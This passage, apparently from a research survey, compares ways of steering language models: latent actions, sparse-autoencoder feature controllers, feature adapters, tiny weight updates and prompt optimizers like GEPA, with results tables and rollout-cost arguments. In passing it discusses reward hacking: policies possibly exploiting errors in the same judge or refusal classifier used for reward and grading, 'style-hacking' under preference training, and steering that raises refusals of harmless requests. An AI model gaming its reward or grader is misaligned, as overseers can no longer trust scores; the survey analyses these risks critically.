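| Dr. GRPO | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
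| DAPO | 0.831 | 0.886 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| BNPO | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

Latent actions raised every average, but the gain for the 7B model was less than half the gain for the 3B model. Codebook size made little difference, with 64, 128 and 256 codes all scoring between 0.893 and 0.897 on the 3B model with GRPO. Reinforcement learning took 1.08 times as long with latent actions as with token-level actions, and the finished system took 1.13 times as long to respond.

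Li and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the extra text and images used to build the codebook. They trained the original models on the same material before fine-tuning them, and average scores fell slightly. The test is incomplete because they did not follow this with token-level reinforcement learning.

Better exploration is a more likely explanation. With GRPO on the role-playing task, the average similarity between replies to the same prompt fell from 0.93 with token choices to 0.80 with latent actions. More varied replies give the algorithm more differences in reward to learn from.

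The scores warrant some caution because the same judge, with the same instructions, supplied the training reward and graded the final replies. The experiment shows that latent actions help a controller raise that judge's score, but a person or an independent judge might not find the replies better.

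## The case for selecting interpretable features

Supporters of sparse autoencoder features argue that a controller can use them to act directly on the model's internal state while keeping its choices readable. Prompts are readable but don't act directly on that state, and no one can read what a learned vector or a codebook entry stands for. A controller that selects sparse autoencoder features adds a vector to the residual stream, but takes it from a dictionary whose entries already have labels. In the mathematics task, the log for one answer might show "mathematical operations" at one token and "comparisons between two quantities" at another.

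A controller that selects features from a finite dictionary can also learn without backpropagation through the base model, as can any controller that picks from a list. Developers can delete dictionary entries before training to rule out a whole category of actions.

### One feature per token

Cho and colleagues call their method Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL). They tested it mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google with 26 layers, using Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. For each task they chose one layer, whose dictionary has about 16,000 features. The controller then does four things at each generated token:

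1. The policy, a two-layer network, reads the residual stream at that layer and gives every feature a score.
2. A mask removes the features that are not yet available for this question.
3. The policy picks one of the remaining features. It samples from its probabilities during training and takes the top-scoring feature during testing.
4. The controller adds that feature's direction to the stream at a fixed strength, and the later layers compute the next token.

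The base model always outputs its most likely token, so all the variety needed to train the policy comes from the policy's own choice of features.

The mask $M_t$ begins as a small set, such as the features that are active most often, and grows as the answer proceeds:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{\, j : f_j(x_t) > 0 \,\}$$

Here $f_j(x_t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$. The controller can therefore strengthen only concepts that the base model has already represented while writing this answer, apart from those in the starting set. Cho and colleagues added the mask to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few early choices.

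After the answer is complete and has received a reward, PPO updates the policy, using the critic's prediction at each token as the baseline. The policy and critic together have 84 million parameters, or 3.3% of the base model's size. Each combination of task and layer requires a separate training run of 1,000 updates on batches of eight questions. On one A100 GPU, a run took 37 minutes for one-token multiple-choice answers and 5.5 hours for GSM8K, where answers could reach 1,024 tokens. The trained controller increases the model's response time by 8–9%.

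Accuracy varies with the fixed strength. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 53.2% at a strength of 10, 55.4% at 50 and 52.3% at 100. The researchers also took an already trained policy and tried three rules that vary the strength from token to token. All three cut GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to about 41%. They did not retrain the policy under these rules, so a controller that learned to choose the feature and the strength together might do better.

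### Results and controls

The main results are averages over three runs with Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | What it measures | Unsteered | CRL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 52.1% | 55.4% | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 30.3% | 30.5% | 0.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer | 60.2% | 65.9% | 5.7 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | The same when the text does settle it | 84.4% | 84.9% | 0.5 |
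| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 3.8% | 4.0% | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 54.6% | 55.7% | 1.0 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 41.5% | 49.1% | 7.7 |
| XSTest | Not refusing harmless requests | 86.4% | 87.6% | 1.3 |

On MMLU and BBQ, the model answers with a single token, so the controller makes one choice per question. GSM8K is the only one of these tests that requires hundreds of choices in a row, and the gain there is one point.

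Much of the controller's MMLU gain comes from correcting the answer format. The unsteered model often replies with an asterisk or a blank instead of a letter. In a matched comparison on one run, it scored 51.5%. Restricting its output to the four valid letters raised that to 55.19%, and the controller reached 55.55%. The restriction therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the controller's gain without using any features. The remaining 0.36 points are not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

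For two other tests, Cho and colleagues compared the learned policy with simpler ways of choosing a feature.

| How the feature is chosen | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17% | 41.46% |
| At random | 58.36% | 45.35% |
| At random, within the mask | 60.16% | 46.96% |
| Most active feature | 59.94% | 48.03% |
| Learned policy, no mask | 62.55% | 48.67% |
| Learned policy, with mask | 65.86% | 49.12% |

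Always choosing the most active feature requires no training, yet it achieved 86% of the policy's gain on HarmBench. The policy's lead of 1.09 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its score across runs (1.59). The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points, so even the total gain is uncertain.

Another weakness of the HarmBench result, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same refusal classifier supplied the training reward and graded the test. They point out that random features, which were never trained on that reward, gained far less than the policy. But a policy that had only learned to exploit the classifier's errors would also beat random features, so this comparison can't show whether the policy's gain reflects a real change in refusals.

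The BBQ result is more convincing. None of the untrained rules beat the unsteered model, but the policy beat it by 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The mask's 3.3-point contribution is harder to explain. The answers are one token long, so the mask has no time to grow, and the benefit presumably comes from the starting set.

A version of CRL that acts on many layers at once scored 87.14% on HarmBench, 38 points higher than the single-layer version, and 89.84% on XSTest. Cho and colleagues nevertheless kept the single-layer version as their main method, because when several features are active at every token, the log no longer shows which one changed the answer.

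The gains were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at about one point each on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ambiguous BBQ. HarmBench rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, and XSTest fell by 1.9 points. The researchers report no GSM8K score for Llama, so we have no direct test of this interface on the running example.

A policy trained for one task can also hurt performance on another. Gemma 2 2B scored 31.0% on GSM8K with the MMLU policy switched on. Cho and colleagues report this as a loss of 10.3 points, which implies an unsteered score of 41.3%. But they list an unsteered score of 54.6% in their main results, which would make the loss nearly 24 points.

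### Using the log

Cho and colleagues present the log, rather than the accuracy gains, as their main contribution. It records the chosen feature and the critic's prediction at every token. This emphasis fits the argument in *Position* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones. Results on the AxBench steering benchmark also showed this weakness.

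Researchers can use the log to find *branch points*, where two attempts at a problem start the same way but diverge because the controller chose different features. In a GSM8K problem about bus passengers, a policy acting at layer 20 chose a feature labelled "code formatting", and the model correctly wrote 120 + 20 = 140. A policy acting at layer 10 chose "pronoun references", and the model made a mistake. Researchers can see from the log which choice mattered, although neither label explains the result.

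The log also shows how varied a policy's choices are. Cho and colleagues measured this as entropy and found 2.9 on HarmBench and 6.7 on GSM8K. Assuming natural logarithms, those values correspond to choosing evenly among about 19 features and about 800 features, respectively. A reviewer could study all the features used on HarmBench in an afternoon, but not all those used on GSM8K.

In one experiment, the researchers used this kind of evidence to improve the controller. They had concluded that the HarmBench policy was choosing from too few features, while the problem on MMLU and XSTest was the critic. They loosened the mask, encouraged exploration and let the policy choose several features at once. The HarmBench score rose by 4.2 points over three runs, while MMLU fell by 3.2 and XSTest by 0.7. This matches their diagnosis, but adding several features also strengthens the steering, and the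 many-layer result suggests that stronger steering raises the HarmBench score anyway.

### Adjusting many features to match preferences

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, dropped the limit of one feature. They wanted to see which features a controller would use to satisfy preference data, in which each prompt $q$ has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Their controller, called an adapter, reads the stream $x$ at layer 12 of a Gemma 2 model and computes an adjustment for every feature:

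$$u = Wx + b, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \tau_i,\, 0)$$

A positive $v_i$ strengthens feature $i$ and a negative one weakens it. If $u_i$ is smaller in magnitude than the learned threshold $\tau_i$, the feature does not change. The dictionary's decoder then turns the adjustments into a change in the stream. The adapter computes new adjustments at every token, although Cho and colleagues class this method as acting once per prompt. On average, the adapter changes 95 features at a time in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

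The adapter learns from the existing responses, without rollouts. Its training minimizes a loss called SimPO:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid q) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the steered model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a scale and $\gamma$ is a margin. The loss falls as the model's probability per token for the preferred response rises relative to that for the rejected one. A penalty discourages the adapter from changing many features. Training requires backpropagation through the frozen layers, as it does for the fixed vectors of Sinii and colleagues.

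The adapter did well by this measure. It cut the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 on the 2B model, compared with 2.19 for training all the weights. On the 9B model it cut the loss from 6.09 to 2.46, which was better than the 2.74 from training all the weights. The best fixed vector for the 2B model reached only 5.39. But Ferrao and colleagues computed their fixed vectors by averaging differences between preferred and rejected responses, so a fixed vector trained directly on the loss might have done much better.

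To find out what the adapter relied on, the researchers had a language model sort the features into categories by label. The "style" category covered punctuation, lists and layout, and "alignment" covered ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety. They then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time.

| Cancelled changes | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
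| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The features the adapter strengthened most in the 2B model included punctuation in code, code comments, legal terminology and dashes. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation over honesty and call this "style-hacking".

The steered models' output casts doubt on that conclusion. The 2B model ran words together without spaces. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies with those of a reference model, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero. Training all of the 9B model's weights with SimPO led to a similar loss but a GSM8K score of 77.8%. Because the two methods reached similar losses in very different ways, the adapter's choice of features may reveal little about ordinary preference training. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the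 adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO doesn't penalize moving away from the original model.

The experiment does show how developers can use labels to forbid a strategy. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not steer style features. The 9B model's win rate recovered to 5.6% and its GSM8K score to 18.6%, both still far below the unsteered model's. In the 2B model, the win rate rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 7.1% to 2.0%.

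### Fixed features without a learned policy

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), who also developed CRL, introduced a method in *CorrSteer* that needs less compute and no reinforcement learning. They ran an unsteered model on questions with known answers and measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with success. They took the features with the highest correlations and set each one's strength to its average activation in successful answers. The steered model then receives the same vectors at every generated token. With 4,000 questions, the process took about nine minutes on one consumer GPU.

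The table compares three versions of CorrSteer with CRL on Gemma 2 2B. "Pruned" means the researchers kept only the features that helped on validation questions. The unsteered scores come from the CorrSteer experiments and differ slightly from the unsteered scores for CRL.

| Test | Unsteered | One fixed feature | One fixed feature per layer | Pruned | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
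| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| HarmBench | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% | 49.1% |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% | 53.1% | 55.7% |

CRL scores two to four points higher than a single fixed feature on all four tests. Both methods add one feature at one layer, so this gap is the best evidence that choosing a feature for each input helps. But fixed features across several layers match CRL on MMLU and BBQ, score much higher on HarmBench, and take far less compute to train.

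The exception is GSM8K, where steering with one fixed feature per layer lowered accuracy by 14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. The researchers suggest that different steps of a solution need different steering, which is the main argument for a policy. CRL avoided this drop but improved on the unsteered model by only a point.

CorrSteer's gains have some of the same weaknesses as CRL's. In one run it scored 56.3% on MMLU, compared with 55.4% for an unsteered model restricted to valid answer letters. But its average over five runs was 55.5%, so the typical benefit beyond formatting is close to zero. On HarmBench, CorrSteer made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In a test of different steering strengths, the standard setting raised the refusal rate from 46.4% to 60.4% for harmful requests and from 2.4% to 21.9% for harmless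 ones.

Features can also guide the training of the base model itself. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to determine how much credit each token receives during reinforcement learning, but never as actions.

### Dependence on the dictionary

A feature controller can add only the features in its dictionary. Suppose the most useful direction is missing, and the closest feature lies at an angle $\theta$ to it. A push of strength $c$ along that feature moves the stream by $c\cos\theta$ in the useful direction and by $c\sin\theta$ in a perpendicular direction. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, then $\sin\theta$ is 0.8, and the side effect is larger than the intended effect.

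A controller that adjusts many features can partly avoid this problem. Since a dictionary has far more features than the stream has dimensions, combinations of features can approximate directions that no single feature matches. But no label describes what the combination does. The limit of one feature per token keeps the CRL log clear but leaves the controller most exposed to gaps in the dictionary. Cho and colleagues attribute the tiny gain on SimpleQA to such a gap, because the public dictionaries cover factual recall poorly.

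A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, and found that larger dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly as smaller ones do. A linear function of the original activation could predict over 90% of the error's size and about half of the error vector itself, so the failures are systematic. It is hard to say how much is missing overall, because published figures for this "dark matter" measure different quantities and are not interchangeable, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The percentage of unexplained variance also doesn't tell us how many concepts are missing.

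Features with several meanings cause a different problem, because strengthening one for its labelled meaning also strengthens its other meanings. Ferrao and colleagues found that style features carried 46% of total feature activation on GSM8K in the 2B model, compared with 16% in the 9B model. They infer that these features also contribute to mathematical reasoning in the smaller model, which would explain why its GSM8K score fell further when the adapter could steer only through other features.

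The choice of dictionary may also affect how much damage steering does. An earlier version of the 2B adapter used a different dictionary and reached almost the same preference loss as the final version, 2.60, but kept 44.1% accuracy on GSM8K instead of 7.1%. Unlike the final version, it also allowed negative feature activations, so the dictionary may not fully explain the difference.

Each new model family needs its own dictionaries, which take a lot of compute and storage to train. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute to build Gemma Scope as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Any number of controllers can share one set of dictionaries, but the Gemma 3 family required a new release, Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) built for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a pretrained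 Gemma 2 model also work on its chat version. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team nevertheless fine-tuned separate dictionaries for the chat models, and has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. No comparable dictionaries are public for closed frontier models.

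## Which interface learns from the fewest trials

A feature dictionary takes a lot of compute to build before its controller can start training, whereas a prompt writer can start right away. The number of rollouts each then needs depends on how often random exploration earns any reward, how many decisions share that reward, how large each action is, and how much the controller learns from each attempt. The clearest reductions in rollouts so far come from programs that read written feedback and rewrite a prompt. But their developers changed the feedback as well as the interface, so the prompts may not be the reason.

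### The wait for a first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The base models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained in simulated worlds succeeded about once in a million attempts when they chose individual actions. After a million attempts, such a model still has a 37% chance of having received no reward.

Now suppose a task has four subgoals, the controller picks each one from eight options, and only one sequence is right. With $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences, random choice succeeds after about 4,096 attempts on average, 244 times sooner. This assumes the controller always reaches the subgoal it picks. If it reached each one only 70% of the time, it would complete a correct sequence in 24% of cases, and success would take about 17,000 attempts on average.

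GRPO needs more than one success, because it learns from a question only when the group of answers contains both successes and failures. In a group of $G$ answers, the chance of that is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures on a question the model solves half the time, 57% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 8% on one it solves 1% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard problem that the model first solves on its tenth attempt, so the model would learn nothing from a group of eight. On an easier problem, solved on the second attempt, most of the eight are unnecessary.

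In the running example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already solves many of the questions, so a learned policy would reach its first success soon at any interface.

### Noise from decisions that didn't matter

The controller must learn which of its decisions affected the reward. Suppose it makes $T$ choices between two options, picking each with equal probability, and only the first choice affects the reward, which is 1 for one option and 0 for the other. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 or −0.5.

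If each choice has its own logit, the gradient of its log-probability is also 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which option the controller took. For the first choice, the signs of the gradient and the advantage always agree, so every rollout contributes +0.25. For each of the other choices they agree only half the time, so the contribution is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. After averaging over $N$ rollouts, the update contains

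$$\text{signal} = 0.25, \qquad \text{noise} = 0.25\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}}$$

The noise falls to the level of the signal when $N = T-1$, so a controller that makes 4 choices needs 3 rollouts and one that makes 500 needs 499. Real controllers share parameters across tokens and may have a critic to filter out some of the noise, so these exact numbers don't apply to them. But the toy case explains why Kobayashi and colleagues' controller stopped improving when it had to choose a new code at every step.

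A model that learns to write prompts by reinforcement learning makes a separate decision for every token. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the model could generate up to 32,768 tokens before it received one reward. That reward was an average over ten answers, which made it more reliable but didn't show which tokens had contributed to it.

If only a few decisions matter, training on those alone should need less data. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this with ReasonMaxxer, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own rollouts, only at positions where the next token is uncertain. On mathematics benchmarks, it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning with orders of magnitude less compute and data.

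### Thirteen trained numbers and 90,000 rollouts

Random exploration also becomes less efficient as actions contain more numbers, but backpropagation through the base model avoids that problem. Training a vector of 4,096 numbers this way therefore doesn't take thousands of times as many rollouts as training a single number.

The reverse is also true, since training very few numbers doesn't guarantee that a few rollouts will be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, added a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

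$$\Delta W = A\,(c_1 R_1 + c_2 R_2 + \dots + c_k R_k)\,B$$

$A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices from a standard decomposition of $W$, and each $R_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $c_i$, which many weight matrices can share. This method, TinyLoRA, modifies the base model's weights, so it is not one of the five interfaces. But like a fixed steering vector, it makes one small change that applies to every question.

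Reinforcement learning of just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store irrelevant as well as useful details of the example solutions. In reinforcement learning, features that correlate with the reward add up over many samples, while the rest cancel out.

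The run still used about 90,000 rollouts, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers to each problem per pass. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which brings the total for one update size to about 1.9 million rollouts. Published rollout counts rarely include such tuning.

Formatting may explain part of the gain on GSM8K. In a second setup, the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The evidence from harder problems is stronger. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Llama models needed more trained numbers than Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, so the running example would probably need more than 13.

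### GEPA: rewriting prompts from failures

A controller can also learn more from each rollout by using the transcript as well as the score. This is the idea behind the prompt optimizer GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built for systems that call a language model one or more times. It keeps a pool of prompts, starting with a simple one, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training questions.
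2. Show a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, and ask for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three questions, and discard it unless the score improves.
4. Run a surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

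In step 1, GEPA finds the best-scoring prompts for each validation question, removes any that another prompt outclasses overall, and picks one of the rest at random to revise, favouring those that lead on more questions. Suppose one prompt solves six of ten questions, and another solves only four but is the only one to solve question nine. Both remain available for revision. On four benchmarks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with about 6 points when GEPA always revised the prompt with the highest average.

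Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO trained LoRA adapters on the model's weights for 24,000 rollouts, and GEPA changed only the prompts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
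| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Answering without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended below its starting score on that benchmark, so the ratio compares GEPA with a run that did not improve the score. On average, GRPO's budget was about six times GEPA's.

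On AIME, the benchmark closest to the running example, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%. The test has only 30 questions, which the model answered five times each, so the six-point gap amounts to fewer than two questions. GEPA led on LiveBench-Math by 0.7 points. These results give little reason to prefer GEPA for mathematics.

GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts were all for training. GRPO also ran on the validation set every 20 steps, which would add 7,500 rollouts on HotpotQA, so counting both methods' rollouts the same way would widen GEPA's advantage.

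GRPO might have done better with other settings. Agrawal and colleagues tuned it by hand and accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update, so the 500 training steps may have included as few as 25 updates. Training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap, so it is less likely that the LoRA adapters caused it.

### What a transcript adds to a score

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and much less when one outcome is rare. If success comes once in a million attempts, a million rewards together carry about 21 bits. A transcript can also show where an attempt went wrong.

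*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this can help when a solution has $L$ steps and $S$ possible choices at each step. The last column applies the paper's growth rates, without constant factors, to the earlier toy case of four subgoals and eight options.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | $S=8$, $L=4$ |
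|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 4,096 |
| Which step contains the first error | $S \times L$ | 32 |
| The first error and its correction | $L$ | 4 |
| The complete correct solution | Constant | 1 |

If the learner knows which step went wrong, it can try up to eight options there, keep the right one and move on. With only a final score, it has to get all four steps right at once. The theory assumes that the learner understands the feedback and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading. GEPA may have to find the error by reading the transcript, and it can guess wrong, so it tests each rewrite before keeping it.

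GEPA's largest leads over GRPO came on HotpotQA and HoVer. On both tasks, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that comparisons like this don't separate the effects of the behaviours a method can express, the efficiency of its optimizer and the information in its feedback. It also cites a simpler prompt search that was competitive overall but did worse than GRPO on some tasks.

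Written feedback can help other interfaces too. AdviSD trained an adviser's weights partly on another model's comments, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues for using critiques directly as a training signal. A critique that identifies the first wrong step could also show which choices a direction or feature controller should change.

### Comparisons with equal or recorded budgets

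In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) compared GEPA, which reads failures, with a simpler method that doesn't. The simpler method repeatedly shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt and scores that prompt on validation questions, then keeps the best prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.1% across GEPA's six benchmarks, but the simpler method used 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70 per benchmark instead of $11.34.

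GEPA did better than the simple method on HotpotQA (65.0% against 59.0%) and LiveBench-Math (64.2% against 59.5%). The simple method reached 63.7% on HotpotQA when Chen gave it 6,120 rollouts. Reading failed attempts therefore seems to help most on tasks with several steps of retrieval or reasoning. Small differences are weak evidence, because these were mostly single runs and the simple method received a much larger budget on HoVer after doing poorly with a small one.

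Chen's results also raise doubts about GRPO's win on AIME. Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% with its original prompt in this study, compared with 38.0% after GRPO training in the earlier comparison, so the change of setup affected the score more than either optimizer had.

StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning (PPO) to train a model that writes prompts. Chen instead kept the model frozen and selected its best prompts. This scored within half a point of PPO on classification, at about a third of the cost. PPO scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU and 2.3 points higher on a set of open-ended tasks.

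Extra rollouts can even make results worse. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the simple method's budget from 620 to 1,860 rollouts raised its validation score but lowered its test score. The more prompts a program compares on a small set of questions, the more likely it is to choose one that scored well by chance. On IFBench, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. A small validation set saves rollouts but makes the choice of prompt less reliable.

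Asawa and colleagues compared a shared prompt optimized by GEPA with a trained adviser that writes separate advice for each question, giving both the same number of reward evaluations during training. On translation from Kalamang, GEPA scored 33.0, about the same as the unaided model, while the adviser scored 45.8. The adviser also scored higher on the tax problems. GEPA's low rollout count is an advantage only when one shared prompt can supply what the base model lacks.

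Newer prompt optimizers have already improved on GEPA:

- *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses adaptively which feedback to use. On a dialogue task, its prompts beat GEPA's by 7.7 points with half the rollouts.
- *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) lets Claude Sonnet 4.6 run the search itself. It outperformed GEPA on every task with the same number of calls to the base model.

GEPA has also improved results on MATH-500, the set of competition problems on which Asawa and colleagues' adviser achieved no significant gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% in one optimization run. Some of the improvement came from formatting rules, such as giving exact values instead of decimals.

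### Costs outside the rollout count

The table gives one or two examples for each interface. Their tasks, base models and gains differ, so we can't use it to rank the interfaces. For example, the feature controller used only 8,000 rollouts per task but raised the GSM8K score by just one point.

| Interface | Example | Rollouts in training | Costs outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, by training the weights | GRPO in the comparison with GEPA | 24,000 | Validation runs; backpropagation through the model |
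| One shared prompt | GEPA | 1,839–7,051 | A model to rewrite prompts; written feedback, where available |
| One shared prompt, from a trained writer | RLPE | About 128,000 graded answers | Training a 9B prompt writer |
| Advice for each question | Advisor Models | 32,000 in the researchers' cost estimate | Running the adviser on every question |
| Soft prompts | INTACT | About 89,000 | Worked solutions for the first stage; backpropagation through the model |
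| Directions, static | Fixed steering vectors | 2,048 per update | Backpropagation through the model |
| Directions, chosen by a policy | Internal reinforcement learning in simulated worlds | Up to 1 million | Expert demonstrations; training the metacontroller |
| Features | Control Reinforcement Learning | 8,000 per task | A sparse autoencoder for the chosen layer |

Paying a strong model to rewrite prompts costs little by comparison. A full run of the search led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost less than $20. GEPA's experiments with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for all six benchmarks, or about $14 each. Using a frontier model as the base model is far more expensive because the base model answers in every rollout. Asawa and colleagues estimated that 32,000 such calls would cost thousands of dollars.

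Feature dictionaries, by contrast, take a lot of compute to build, but many controllers can share one. A developer who needs one controller for a model without a public dictionary would have to build a dictionary just for that controller. A metacontroller also requires training before any reward arrives, and Kobayashi and colleagues' base models were too small to indicate how much compute this would take for a large language model.

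The number of rollouts matters most when people grade the answers. At a hypothetical $5 per answer, grading would cost about $9,200 for GEPA's budget on AIME and $120,000 for GRPO's, and the fees for rewriting prompts would hardly matter. With an automatic checker, each score is almost free, so a developer might accept more rollouts to avoid building a dictionary or running an adviser on every question.

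### A fair test of the five interfaces

A controller that makes fewer, larger decisions can learn from far fewer attempts when the base model can do each part of a task but almost never combines the parts by chance, although the evidence comes from simulated worlds. Prompt search can improve some language-model systems within a few thousand rollouts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) capped GEPA at 1,000 scored attempts in tasks with exploitable rewards. On two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning used slightly more than that in a single batch. How soft prompts, directions and features compare is still unknown, because none of the comparisons above gave them equal budgets.

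To answer this question, researchers would need to vary the interface and the feedback separately. Five controllers could steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same mathematics questions, first with only the checker's score of 0 or 1 and then with a critique that names the first wrong step. A controller that writes prompts could read the critique directly. For the others, a program could convert the critique into a separate reward for each step.

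*P^2O* (2026), which trains a model's prompts and weights together, counts the budget in a good way. Its cap on prompt search includes training runs, calls to the model that rewrites prompts, and validation runs. With a cap of 24,000, three random seeds and ten combinations of interface and feedback, the experiment would take 720,000 rollouts, plus tuning for each method. The experiment should also include a second set of questions that the base model almost never solves, where the size of each decision ought to matter most.

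Any advantage prompts have in learning speed comes from the interface if they still learn fastest when every controller gets the same critiques, and from the feedback if they learn fastest only when they alone receive critiques.

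## Which interface can produce the most behaviours

A controller's abilities depend on which internal states it can put the base model into, which answers it can make the model give, and which of those answers training will find. These can vary separately. For example, two controllers might both get Llama 3.1 8B to answer 2,500 while leaving its residual stream in very different states. An interface might also allow a perfect controller that no training method would find.

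A controller that chooses output tokens can produce the widest range of answers, because it can write "2,500" whatever the base model was about to write. This is trivial, since the controller has then solved the problem itself. An adviser can do the same by putting the answer in its message. A more useful comparison is what each interface can get the *base model* to do when the controller supplies less than the answer.

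### How the interfaces nest

Some interfaces contain others, in the sense that the larger one can copy anything the smaller one does.

| Smaller interface | Larger interface | How the larger one copies the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Soft prompt of the same length | Use the embeddings of the prompt's own words |
| Soft prompt | Prefix at every layer | Use the vectors the model would compute at those positions |
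| One feature at a fixed strength | Direction at the same layer | Add that feature's vector |
| Fixed direction after the last layer | Output tokens | Give each token a fixed bonus or penalty |
| Any prompt | A new direction at each token, after the last layer | Add the difference the prompt would make at that token |

In 2021, Li and Liang ranked hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes from least to most expressive, based on their experiments. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares how many texts a model can generate from one hard token and from one soft vector. If the model always takes its most likely token, a single hard token at the start can lead to at most as many texts as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The paper constructs a transformer in which a single soft vector can lead to any text up to a given length. In a real model, LLaMA 7B,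 trying each of the 32,000 tokens produced 24,426 different continuations. Varying one soft vector instead produced 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without an exhaustive search.
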